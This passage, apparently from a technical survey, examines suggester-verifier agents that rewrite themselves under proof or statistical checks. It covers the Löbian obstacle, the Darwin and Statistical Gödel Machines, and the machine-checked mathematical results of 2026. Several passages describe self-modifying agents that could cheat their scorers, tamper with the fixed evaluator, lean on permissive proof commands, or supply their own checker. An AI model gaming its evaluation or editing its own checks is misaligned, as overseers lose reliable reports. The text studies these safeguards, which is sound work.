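| Fixed verifier | Everything except the verifier, its theory and the fallback policy | The verifier and the truth of its theorems |
| Milawa's switch | The checker, but not the set of provable statements | The first checker, the switching code and the truth of the theorems |
| Stronger theory for a weaker one | Everything, for a limited number of generations | The first theory, including its large sets |
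| Model polymorphism | Everything, for any number of updates | The existence of t large sets for every t |
| Simple statements only | Everything, but with a weaker theory each time | The first theory, including its consistency axioms |
| Amin's tower | The interpreters and the standards for changing them | Lean's kernel and the definition of "the same result" |

### Three proposals from logicians

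Other proposals change the logic of provability or belief. *An Arithmetical Interpretation of Verification and Intuitionistic Knowledge* (2016) describes Artemov's Logic of Proofs, which replaces "F is provable" with "t is a proof of F", where t names a particular proof. This logic includes explicit reflection, the step from "t is a proof of F" to F, which an agent can already take for a proof it has received. A further axiom in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* allows the step from "t is a proof that F is provable" to F. Both steps need a particular proof t, so neither covers all the proofs a successor might find later.

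In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver proposes adding the notion that a statement is "assertible", meaning that someone could give it a perfect rational justification. His system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible too. It avoids contradiction by leaving out the step from "A is assertible" to A. The builders could let the verifier accept a proof that the target theorem is assertible. By Weaver's results, this is safe for statements of arithmetic if the underlying theory is sound. But the agent still could not approve a successor with the same verifier, for the same reason that it could not if the verifier accepted a proof that T proves the target theorem.

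Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, instead drops the step from □A to □□A, which Löb's proof depends on. In a logic of knowledge, this means an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. Such an agent can hold that everything it knows is true without running into Löb's theorem. This may describe people well, but it doesn't help an agent that relies on proofs in ZFC, because the step is a mathematical fact about provability in ZFC and the builders can't choose to drop it.

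### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Researchers disagree about whether a self-improving system would ever need to get past the obstacle. Those who doubt it point out that the system chooses its own changes, so it can choose ones that are easy to analyse. For instance, it could divide the possible states of a pumping station into a few hundred groups and list every move between groups that a new controller might cause. A program can then check every path through the list without assuming that the controller makes good decisions. Engineers already verify complicated software this way. Some safe changes would be too hard to analyse, but the system could do without them.

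A related argument is that an agent can still improve a lot when its top level is fixed. In today's machine learning, the training procedure can stay the same while the system it produces becomes far more capable. This is less reassuring if the trained system starts to design its own successors, because the fixed procedure may have no control over them.

The opposing argument is that small risks add up over many changes. If a system makes a billion changes to itself, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, it should expect about a thousand corruptions. To keep the total risk below 1%, the chance for each change has to be below about one in 100 billion. Careful informal reasoning is far less reliable than that, and formal proof is the only known method that might be reliable enough.

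Direct analysis also gets harder as the changes accumulate. The first version cannot examine the millionth, whose design may rest on principles nobody has discovered. It has to rely on an argument that each version, having been approved by a safe predecessor, will approve only safe successors, and the obstacle blocks this kind of argument.

A system that changes itself many times has good reason to require proofs, but this doesn't justify letting it replace its verifier freely. A fixed verifier can check a billion proofs as well as one. But its mistakes would not be independent, so the billion changes might all be sound or all depend on the same fault. The repairs to Lean in the summer of 2026 suggest that the chance of such a fault is far above one in 100 billion. Proving more about successors would not reduce that chance, because the same verifier would have to accept those proofs.

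The argument from unfamiliar designs is stronger. A fixed verifier can screen new proposers for as long as they run behind it, and Milawa's method can make the verifier faster. Neither is enough if the successor is to have a different kind of safeguard, perhaps one that does not check proofs at all. If people can still understand the new safeguard, they can decide from outside the system whether it is good enough, as they did for the first version. The obstacle becomes a practical problem when people can no longer understand the safeguard and the system has to decide for itself.

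## How much of the proposer's ability is lost by demanding proofs?

The verifier makes the agent pass up every good action that the proposer cannot prove to be at least as good as the default. The loss in a given situation is the expected utility of the best available action minus that of the best action for which the proposer can find a proof in time. When the pump vibrates, the best action is rebuilding the control system, with an expected utility of 0.90, and the best action with a proof is the repair, with 0.70, so the loss is 0.20.

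The loss can't exceed 0.40 here, because waiting, at 0.50, always has a trivial proof. The definition assumes that the proposer submits the best action it can prove. If the proposer prefers to divert the load, the station loses a further 0.19, but that loss isn't caused by demanding proofs.

An agent without a verifier might not get the full 0.90 either, because its proposer can be wrong about which actions are good. Suppose the unproved actions the proposer prefers are worth 0.90 when it is right and 0.30 when it is wrong. Following its advice then beats the repair only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. Demanding proofs therefore loses the most value when the proposer would have been reliable anyway.

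### Why the loss may be small

Because the verifier looks only at the finished proof, the proposer can search for it with guesses, analogies, simulations or anything else.

Being free to search for proofs in any way helps the proposer a great deal. The original Gödel machine starts with a much blinder search, which gives each proof-writing program running time in proportion to a fixed probability (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*). A shorter paper by Schmidhuber, also titled *Gödel Machines*, shows that if the right program has probability P, the search takes at most about 1/P times as long as running that program alone. With six possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of 1 in 6²⁰, so the search could take nearly 4 quadrillion times as long. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its order of complexity because this factor stays the same however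 hard the problem is. A proposer that has learned which methods usually work can try those first, and language models now find proofs that no blind search would reach in practice.

The proposer can also choose designs that are easy to prove things about. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, recommend that engineers design any system containing an AI agent so that it can be proved safe, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. The usual method, which proof-carrying code also uses for loops, is to find an invariant, here one that rules out the bad outcome.

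At the pumping station, the proposer could suggest a rebuilt control system in which every command passes through a small module that never lets the reservoir run dry. Suppose this guarantees an expected utility of 0.55, and the module's restrictions lower the true value of rebuilding from 0.90 to 0.85. The proposer can now prove, without analysing the rest of the new system, that rebuilding is better than waiting, and the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

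### Good actions without a usable proof

Some true statements have no proof in T, and a target theorem could be one of them. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which a Gödel machine never proves any target theorem, however much computing power it has.

Other statements have proofs, but only enormous ones. Kurt Gödel pointed this out in 1936. An example is the sentence "no proof of this sentence in T has fewer than N symbols", where N is a large number. If T had such a short proof, the sentence would be false, and T could prove its negation by checking that proof, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, then, the sentence has no short proof, which makes it true. T can still prove it by checking every text with fewer than N symbols and confirming that none is a proof of it, but this takes far more than N symbols.

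Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked a version of this argument in Lean. They set the limit with a function that uses repeated exponentiation, and its value at 4 is 2 to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. In their numbering, a proof with n characters has a number of roughly 2ⁿ, so every proof of the sentence for 4 has at least about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ characters, a number with almost 20,000 digits.

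The sentence has a short proof in a stronger theory, though. The argument that it is true takes only a few lines, and it needs nothing beyond T except the assumption that T is consistent. Saitou and Noguchi also verified a more general theorem by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski. Take any sentence σ that T cannot prove, and any computable function f, however fast it grows. Adding σ as an axiom then shortens the proof of some theorem of T by more than f allows: if the shortest proof with σ has size m, the shortest proof without it is larger than f(m). We can see why by supposing that some f did limit the shortening:

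1. For any sentence φ, the theory T plus σ has a short proof of "σ or φ", because σ is an axiom.
2. If T proves "σ or φ" at all, f gives an upper limit on the size of its shortest proof. A program could check every text up to that size, and so find out whether T proves "σ or φ".
3. T proves "σ or φ" exactly when T plus "not σ" proves φ. The program could therefore tell, for every φ, whether T plus "not σ" proves it.
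4. T plus "not σ" is consistent, since T does not prove σ. By a theorem of Alonzo Church, no program can tell which statements a consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves. So no such f exists.

Gödel claimed in 1936 that proofs also get drastically shorter when a theory about numbers is extended to cover sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. Buss (1994) gave the first publicly known proof in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*. The choice of axioms affects proof length even in very simple theories. Presburger arithmetic covers whole numbers with addition but not multiplication, and a program can decide every statement in it. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) describes a series of sentences whose proofs grow polynomially under one set of axioms and at least double-exponentially under another.

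These results don't show that the target theorem for rebuilding a pumping station has an enormous shortest proof. Logicians designed most of the known examples to have long proofs, and even the more natural ones, such as Harvey Friedman's statements about finite trees, have little to do with machinery. The results do give the agent's builders a reason to choose strong axioms they believe, since a theorem whose shortest proof is impractically long in one theory may have a short proof in another. But every added axiom enlarges the trusted base.

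Ordinary control systems present more mundane obstacles. A system with 40 valves, each open or shut, has about a trillion combinations, and without a good invariant a proof may have to deal with a large share of them. An action's consequences may also be uncertain in a way that no axiom describes. Expected utility allows for uncertainty, but a proof still needs bounds on the probabilities. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to an AI coding agent. The tool can confuse an agent used to a different setup, even though adding it seems certain to help. Its effect depends on how the underlying model was trained, which no known axioms describe.

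### In what sense is a Gödel machine optimal?

Schmidhuber proved a theorem that seems to contradict all this, because he calls every rewrite a Gödel machine makes "globally optimal". The version in his shorter paper holds for any utility function that can be written down formally, provided the axioms are consistent. If the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, running the new program now has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different program later.

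The proof is a few lines long. The utility of continuing as before already includes every rewrite the searcher would find later, so if one of those were worth waiting for, the target theorem would be false. This argument needs the target theorem to be true, and a consistent theory can prove false statements, so it is safer to assume that the axioms are sound.

"Optimal" here means better than anything the machine would otherwise have found and proved. Schmidhuber states that the result is relative to the machine's resource limits and its initial strategy for finding proofs. If the machine can never find a proof about rebuilding the control system, the comparison leaves out that option. A Gödel machine that proved the target theorem for the repair would make a globally optimal choice in this sense, and its loss would still be 0.20. A machine that never proves any target theorem also satisfies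 the optimality theorem, because it never rewrites itself.

### What can the agent learn from a failed search?

When no proof arrives, the agent does not know whether the proposal was bad or the proposer just failed to find a proof. Kang and Kim prove that, in general, even a very good proposer cannot remove this doubt, so the agent cannot treat its failure as a sign that no proof exists. They call this result Proposer Independence.

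They consider a loop that receives a statement and lets a proposer offer a limited number of candidate proofs. The loop answers "yes" as soon as the verifier accepts one, and "no" if they all fail. The proposer and the rule that sets the limit can be any programs that always finish. For proofs in a theory such as ZFC, assuming it is consistent, the result has three parts:

- Every "yes" is correct, because the loop has a proof.
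- The loop answers "no" to infinitely many statements that do have proofs.
- Without a limit, the loop can be made to find every proof there is, but it then runs forever on any statement that has none.

The loop must give infinitely many wrong answers. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of the exceptions, and the corrected loop would decide for every statement whether it has a proof, which Church's theorem rules out. This argument holds however the proposer works, whether it is a program that lists texts in alphabetical order or a model trained on every proof ever written. The trained model will find far more proofs within the limit, but its failures still do not establish that no proof exists.

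The practical effect could be small. "Infinitely many" might mean only one statement in a billion, and the result holds only if the supply of statements is unlimited. With two possible observations and four possible actions, the pumping station's agent faces only eight target theorems, and a table with eight entries could in principle hold the right answers. The result matters more for an agent that may propose any program as its successor.

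A wrong "no" is also safe, because the agent then takes the default action. Kang and Kim point out that a mathematician whose search fails loses only the effort spent searching. The agent also loses whatever the proposal would have gained over the default action.

### Does a general agent have to be unverifiable?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a system cannot be both fully general and certifiably safe. The first part of the argument is that, even for systems that do not change, no verifier can accept every safe system, accept no unsafe ones, and always answer in a reasonable time. One reason is Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

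A suggester-verifier agent will refuse some safe proposals, and its builders expect this. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe, but it allows one that is always right when it accepts a program and may refuse any other.

The second part concerns systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita assumes a method of modification that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and proves that no algorithm can then decide, for every self-modifying system, whether its safety will survive the next modification. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But the verifier is meant to block any change that makes a safe system unsafe, so the assumption is false if the verifier works and the target theorem covers the relevant kind of safety.

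The conclusion is also too strong, because even if an algorithm can't decide the question for every system, there can still be a proof about a particular one. Suppose all commands to a pump pass through a fixed filter that blocks speeds above the motor's limit. The agent could keep replacing everything behind the filter indefinitely, and one short proof would still show that the pump never exceeds the limit.

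Gumbau Mezquita discusses such arrangements, including shielding and proof-carrying code, and regards them as sacrifices that any safe design has to make. A suggester-verifier agent sacrifices the good changes that its proposer cannot prove. The theorems do not determine whether the pumping station loses 0.001 or 0.40 as a result.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: benchmarks instead of proofs

Zhang and colleagues concluded that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, so their Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then goes through 80 rounds like this:

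1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. On the main benchmark, it tries 50 more if it can still edit code, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

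The main benchmark was SWE-bench, which consists of programming tasks in existing software projects. The first agent scored 20.0% and the best one 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had, for example, given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. The improvements carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first agent then solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one 59.5%.

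The best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted a version only if it scored at least as well as its parent would have rejected both, and this path to the best agent would have been lost. A target theorem about the whole future could in principle allow a temporary setback, but the proposer would have to prove in advance that later gains would outweigh it.

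In exchange, the system gives up any guarantee about a particular change. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on 200 tasks and about 13 on 60 tasks. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also tends to make the winner look better than it is. Chance cannot explain a 30-point gain, but it could explain many of the individual steps. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made only to raise the score could introduce security flaws or unwanted behaviour that the benchmark does not measure. They ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

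The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, but keeps the evaluation fixed and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents as well. So even without requiring proofs, the builders did not let the agents change how their changes were evaluated.

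### Statistical Gödel Machines: limiting the chance of a mistake

Wu and colleagues keep more of the original guarantee by requiring a statistical certificate for each change. Their system freezes the new and current versions, runs both on fresh test cases, and adopts the new one only if such a good result would be very unlikely without a real improvement. It also limits the total error probability to δ and assigns part of this to each test beforehand. One schedule allows attempt k an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). If δ is 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.008 and the tenth about 0.0005. These probabilities never total more than 0.05, so the probability that the system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%.

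This holds however the proposer picks its candidates, as long as the test cases are a fair sample of the tasks that matter and no candidate can alter the testing code.

One experiment involved choosing how finely a program should divide up a curve to estimate the area under it. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs with 40 proposals each:

| Rule for adopting a change | Runs with at least one non-improving change | Average final score | Average number of paired tests |
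|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening on 8 cases | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at the 5% level | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within the total error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Rejecting every change avoids all mistakes but loses about 30 points. The error budget also avoided mistakes while keeping the gains, but it took 8.9 times as many tests as screening and raised the final score by less than 2 points. When the researchers required more accurate estimates of the area, screening alone made no mistakes and reached the same final score, so the certificates only added work.

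Requiring a statistical certificate can also block real improvements, because there may be too little evidence to certify them. Wu and colleagues calculated that one of their tests, run at the 5% level with at most 512 observations, would have a 28.7% chance of accepting a change with a true gain of 0.10. If the change were the tenth attempt under the error budget, that chance would fall to 4.6%.

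They also tried the method on an image classifier. The first proposal was to continue training with a lower learning rate, which adjusts the model in smaller steps. It passed, and accuracy on images kept for a final check rose from 65.36% to 77.35%. The second proposal lowered the rate again and failed. In 25,000 comparisons, the new version was right and the old one wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times. In the final check, the rejected version was just 0.04 percentage points more accurate, so rejecting it lost almost no accuracy.

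At the pumping station, this method could approve rebuilding the control system without a proof. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many paired trials are enough for a simple version of their test. With an error probability of 0.025 and a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement, the formula gives these numbers:

| Action | Gain over waiting | Paired trials |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | 0.40 | 148 |
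| Repair | 0.20 | 592 |
| Divert | 0.01 | About 236,000 |

After 148 successful trials, the agent could rebuild and avoid the loss of 0.20. But somebody would first have to rebuild the control systems of 148 similar stations, or run the trials in a sufficiently accurate simulator. A proof requires no trials, so it can cover even the first attempt.

The certificate compares only two versions on one kind of test, so it also gives up the Gödel machine's comparison with everything the machine might find later. It concerns average results, so it puts no limit on rare disasters. A control system that floods the station once in 10,000 trials would get through 148 trials without a flood about 98.5% of the time.

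## What have language models achieved when a proof checker judges their work?

In 2024 a language model paired with a proof checker could solve about half the problems in a school mathematics competition. In November 2026 such a pair proved the Riemann hypothesis. Like a suggester-verifier agent, these pairs combine an untrusted proposer with a checker that accepts or rejects its proposals, so their record is the best evidence of how much a proposer can do under this arrangement. However, they only produce theorems and never act on them.

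### How the pair works

Somebody first writes the statement in the checker's language. This one, in Lean, is that two pumps which each deliver at most 50 litres a second deliver at most 100 together:

```lean
theorem total_flow (a b : Nat) (ha : a ≤ 50) (hb : b ≤ 50) :
    a + b ≤ 100 := by
  exact Nat.add_le_hundred ha hb
```

The first two lines are fixed, and the model writes the third. Here it has cited a lemma that does not exist, a common mistake. Lean rejects the proof and reports the unknown name. The model receives the error message and tries again, perhaps with `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic that works here. The loop ends when Lean accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

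Accepted proofs can also serve as training data, because the checker has confirmed that each one is correct. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way. Its developers used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, with many versions of each, and AlphaProof received a reward whenever it proved or disproved one. Bad translations did little harm, since AlphaProof could still train on them. But for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems, because a proof of the wrong statement would have earned no points. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, taking up to three days on some. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, the standard of a silver medal.

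Newer systems organise the search more elaborately. Goedel-Architect, for example, plans definitions and lemmas, then revises the plan when parts of the proof fail. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solves 99.2% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics. Lean has a public leaderboard for harder problems, most of which have a known solution in ordinary prose. People review each problem statement before it enters the collection, and Comparator, the tool for untrusted proofs, checks the answers. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover leads the leaderboard with 264 problems solved.

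### Which of the 2026 results did a machine check?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced results on ten problems with no progress on their main questions for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a proof that non-sofic groups exist, a central open question in group theory. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model at the time, found the arguments using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean. AlphaProof had searched for its proofs in Lean from the start, but OpenAI used Lean at the end, to confirm arguments the model had already found. All ten proofs are complete, and Quartz (2026) reports that the files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step.

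The October release was much larger and only partly machine-checked. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Kang and Kim note that the count was 719 three days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

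In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found a complete Lean proof for 42% of the results. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Within four days of the release, three proofs had been removed from the catalogue and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

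How much work that takes depends on the statement. One of the October theorems shows that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. An expert can read it in a few minutes, although the paper behind it has 199 pages.

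At the other extreme, a committee of five physicists and mathematicians spent weeks on the definitions in OpenAI's existence proof for quantum Yang–Mills theory. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that a version without matter is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In a statement of 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*) described their task as comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones, and they had finished by 25 November. They wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's original theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission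 passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which a proof checker cannot detect.

A statement about a pumping station could be too weak in the same way. Suppose the builders want a controller that supplies the town without ever flooding the station, but someone formalises only the requirement not to flood. If no water comes in by itself, a controller that keeps every pump switched off can be proved to meet that requirement, even though it never supplies the town.

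In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP within four hours of each other. The problem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the permanent adds up the products from every way of picking one number in each row without using a column twice. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. A computer can find the determinant of a table with 20 rows in several thousand steps, but the permanent, written out in full, has about 2.4 quintillion products. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no combination of additions and multiplications avoids this kind of growth in work. One of OpenAI's ten August results was a lower bound on the permanent of order n⁴/log n, where n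 is the number of rows, for a restricted kind of calculation. The new proofs show that the work grows faster than any power of n.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs of VP ≠ VNP are both machine-checked. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof has a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, all written by Claude, and that Anthropic released it before any mathematician had checked it. OpenAI's proof takes a different route. It has about 440,000 lines, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

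### How the Riemann hypothesis passed

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He released it as a Lean library of 17 million lines, without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version had run past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument himself.

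The proof was machine-checked within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The library proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools made the comparison.
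4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof as plain data, so no hostile code in the library could affect them.

The fourth check mattered more than usual because, as Maier notes, some of the code skips Lean's front-end checks and leaves everything to the kernel. Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past Lean the same way in July, and such a trick could go unnoticed in a library of 17 million lines. The volunteers therefore also used two new checkers, con-leche and con-ron. Each comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof, whereas Carneiro's Lean4Lean is only partly verified.

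The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) that Claude wrote the proof checker con-leche. If con-leche had been the only checker, Claude would have supplied both the proof and the means of approving it, which a suggester-verifier agent must never allow. But con-leche has its own correctness proof that others can check, and two other checkers, Nanoda and Lean4Lean, also accepted Claude's proof. Lean's official checker had accepted every module too, but as of 22 November it had not finished checking the whole export in a single run.

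A long proof in prose fared differently. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written without AI, appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

| Result | What Lean checked | What people had to settle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, August | All ten proofs | Whether the ten statements are the intended ones |
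| OpenAI's catalogue, October | Proofs for 42% of the results | The remaining proofs, and whether the formal statements match the problems |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory | The existence proof | A statement that was too weak at first |
| VP ≠ VNP | Both proofs | Whether the definitions are the standard ones |
| Riemann hypothesis | The whole proof | Nothing new, since the statement was already in Mathlib |

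### A prover that rewrites its own workflow

Li and colleagues combined a proof checker with the Darwin Gödel Machine's method of letting agents rewrite their own code. A fixed part of their system runs Lean, scores the agents and manages the list of tasks. The agents may change the prompts, the tools, the procedure for attempting a proof and the procedure for rewriting all of these. The underlying language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, stays the same.

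The first agent made a single attempt at each proof. The system then ran for 15 generations, with up to three new agents in each, and tested every agent on 76 tasks. The tasks got harder as the agents improved. If the best agent in a generation solved more than 30% of the tasks, the system could retire up to six tasks that every agent had solved. A harder task replaced a retired one once the best agent had mastered at least 70% of that level.

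An agent that can rewrite code next to the scoring program could cheat, so the fixed part ignores whatever an agent reports about its own success and runs every proof through Lean again, together with the original statement. It rejects proofs that contain gaps or commands that could swap in another theorem. The agents' code runs in separate processes on a copy of the files, and the system undoes or rejects any change it detects in the fixed part.

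On 244 miniF2F problems not used in the selection, the first agent solved 12.7% and the best later one 45.1%. In a second run, where the 76 tasks never changed, the best agent solved 32.0% of the same problems. Once those agents could solve a stable group of tasks, further rewriting mostly refined what they already did. The comparison somewhat favors the run with changing tasks, because the researchers tested nine agents from that run on the 244 problems and only two from the other. There was only one run of each kind.

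The successful agents settled on a simple routine of writing a whole proof, running Lean and using the error messages to repair the proof, with a limit on the number of attempts. Most of their new tools checked that a lemma existed before the proof cited it. Agents that allowed themselves ten or twelve repairs did worse, partly because the growing error histories caused calls to time out. Some agents tried to plan lemmas, prove them separately and then assemble the theorem, but the assembly usually failed, and only a finished theorem counted towards the score. This may be why the best agent scored so far below Goedel-Architect's 99.2%, although the two systems also use different models.

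Many of the agents also learned to try `native_decide` early. This command relies on compiled code, as did Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The scoring evidently allowed the command, so the scores would probably be somewhat lower under a verifier that accepted only Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean verified each proof in this experiment, but, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine, nothing guaranteed that a rewrite improved the agent. One rewritten agent solved only 13% of its tasks, while the first agent had solved 37% of the original, easier ones. The system could try each version because a bad one wasted only computing time.

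### Programs that come with proofs

The same loop can produce software. Somebody writes a specification, and the model writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. This Lean program keeps a pump's speed below a limit:

```lean
def limitSpeed (requested top : Nat) : Nat :=
  min requested top

theorem limitSpeed_le (requested top : Nat) :
    limitSpeed requested top ≤ top :=
  Nat.min_le_right requested top
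```

The theorem would also hold for a program that always returned 0. To rule that out, the specification needs a second theorem stating that the program returns any requested speed within the limit unchanged.

In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published the largest benchmark of this kind of work, which they call vericoding. They supplied the specifications and tested models that anybody could use at the time:

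| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The tasks differed between languages, and so did the amount of proving left to the model. Dafny and Verus pass most of the logical steps to an automated solver, so the model only has to supply invariants and hints. Lean needs a proof that its kernel can check step by step. Success rates are higher in Dafny and Verus, but their trusted base is larger because users have to trust the solver.

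Those rates are more than a year old, and they were already rising fast. The best score on an easier task, adding missing hints to finished Dafny programs, had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models that now settle open problems in Lean would presumably do far better on the 2025 specifications. AI agents have since written whole verified programs, such as the compression library lean-zip and the checkers that Philipp tested with planted faults.

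### How close is this to a suggester-verifier agent?

The design's central idea has held up well. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when nobody could explain it from beginning to end. They did not have to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. The builders of a pumping station would be in the same position if their proposer submitted a plan too complicated for anyone to understand.

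The agent's builders would find it harder to get the target theorem right, though. In all the prominent results of 2026, people chose the statements or at least examined them afterwards, and for Yang–Mills theory this took five experts several weeks. Nobody reads the agent's theorems while it runs, so its builders have to do all of that checking in advance, on the definition of EU.

A failed search also does a mathematician little harm. OpenAI's model produced a publishable result on about 9% of the problems it received in October, and the rest stayed open. If the agent's proposer succeeded that rarely, the station would run on its fallback policy more than nine times out of ten. Target theorems about pumps are unlikely to be as deep as open problems in number theory, so a real proposer might succeed much more often. But it would also have less time, since AlphaProof could spend three days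 on a problem and a vibrating pump may fail sooner.

Which valid proof the model finds also matters at the pumping station, because a proof about diverting the load leads to a different outcome from a proof about repairing the pump. Any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish the same result.

Kang and Kim distinguish showing that a proof exists, which takes only one checked proof, from showing that a system is safe, which is a claim about every input the system could ever receive. No number of successful tests can establish that claim, but a proof can, as it does for the infinitely many zeros of the zeta function. Mathematicians define the zeta function exactly and don't have to measure anything to check the definition, but a proof that the pumping station will never flood has to begin with a description of pumps, pipes and rainfall. None of the theorems that language models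 proved in 2026 depended on such a description.

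## Does a proof about a formal model say anything about the world?

The pumping station's agent has to describe pumps, pipes and rainfall, because its target theorem is about EU, a function that people defined. We can learn about the real station from a proof of the theorem only if EU describes the station well enough. We can conclude from the proof that an action is good only if EU also ranks outcomes as people would.

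### A valid proof for a worse action

Suppose the agent can slow the vibrating pump to half speed instead of leaving it at full speed until the engineer arrives. The builders' definition of EU covers two equally likely possibilities:

| State of the pump | Wait | Slow the pump |
|---|---|---|
| It would last at full speed | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| It would fail at full speed | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expected utility | 0.50 | 0.70 |

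Slowing the pump is at least as good as waiting in both states, so the proposer can prove the target theorem without knowing how likely either state is. Better data about worn seals could not overturn the proof.

But the builders left silt out of the model. After heavy rain the river carries silt into the station, and at half speed the water moves so slowly that the silt settles and blocks the main pipe. A blocked pipe is worth 0.10 whatever the state of the pump. At full speed the silt passes through harmlessly. If the water is silty half the time, slowing the pump is really worth 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40, which is less than waiting.

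The proof is correct, and the verifier is right to accept it. But slowing the pump is the worse action whenever the chance of silt is above one in three, and nothing in EU refers to silt.

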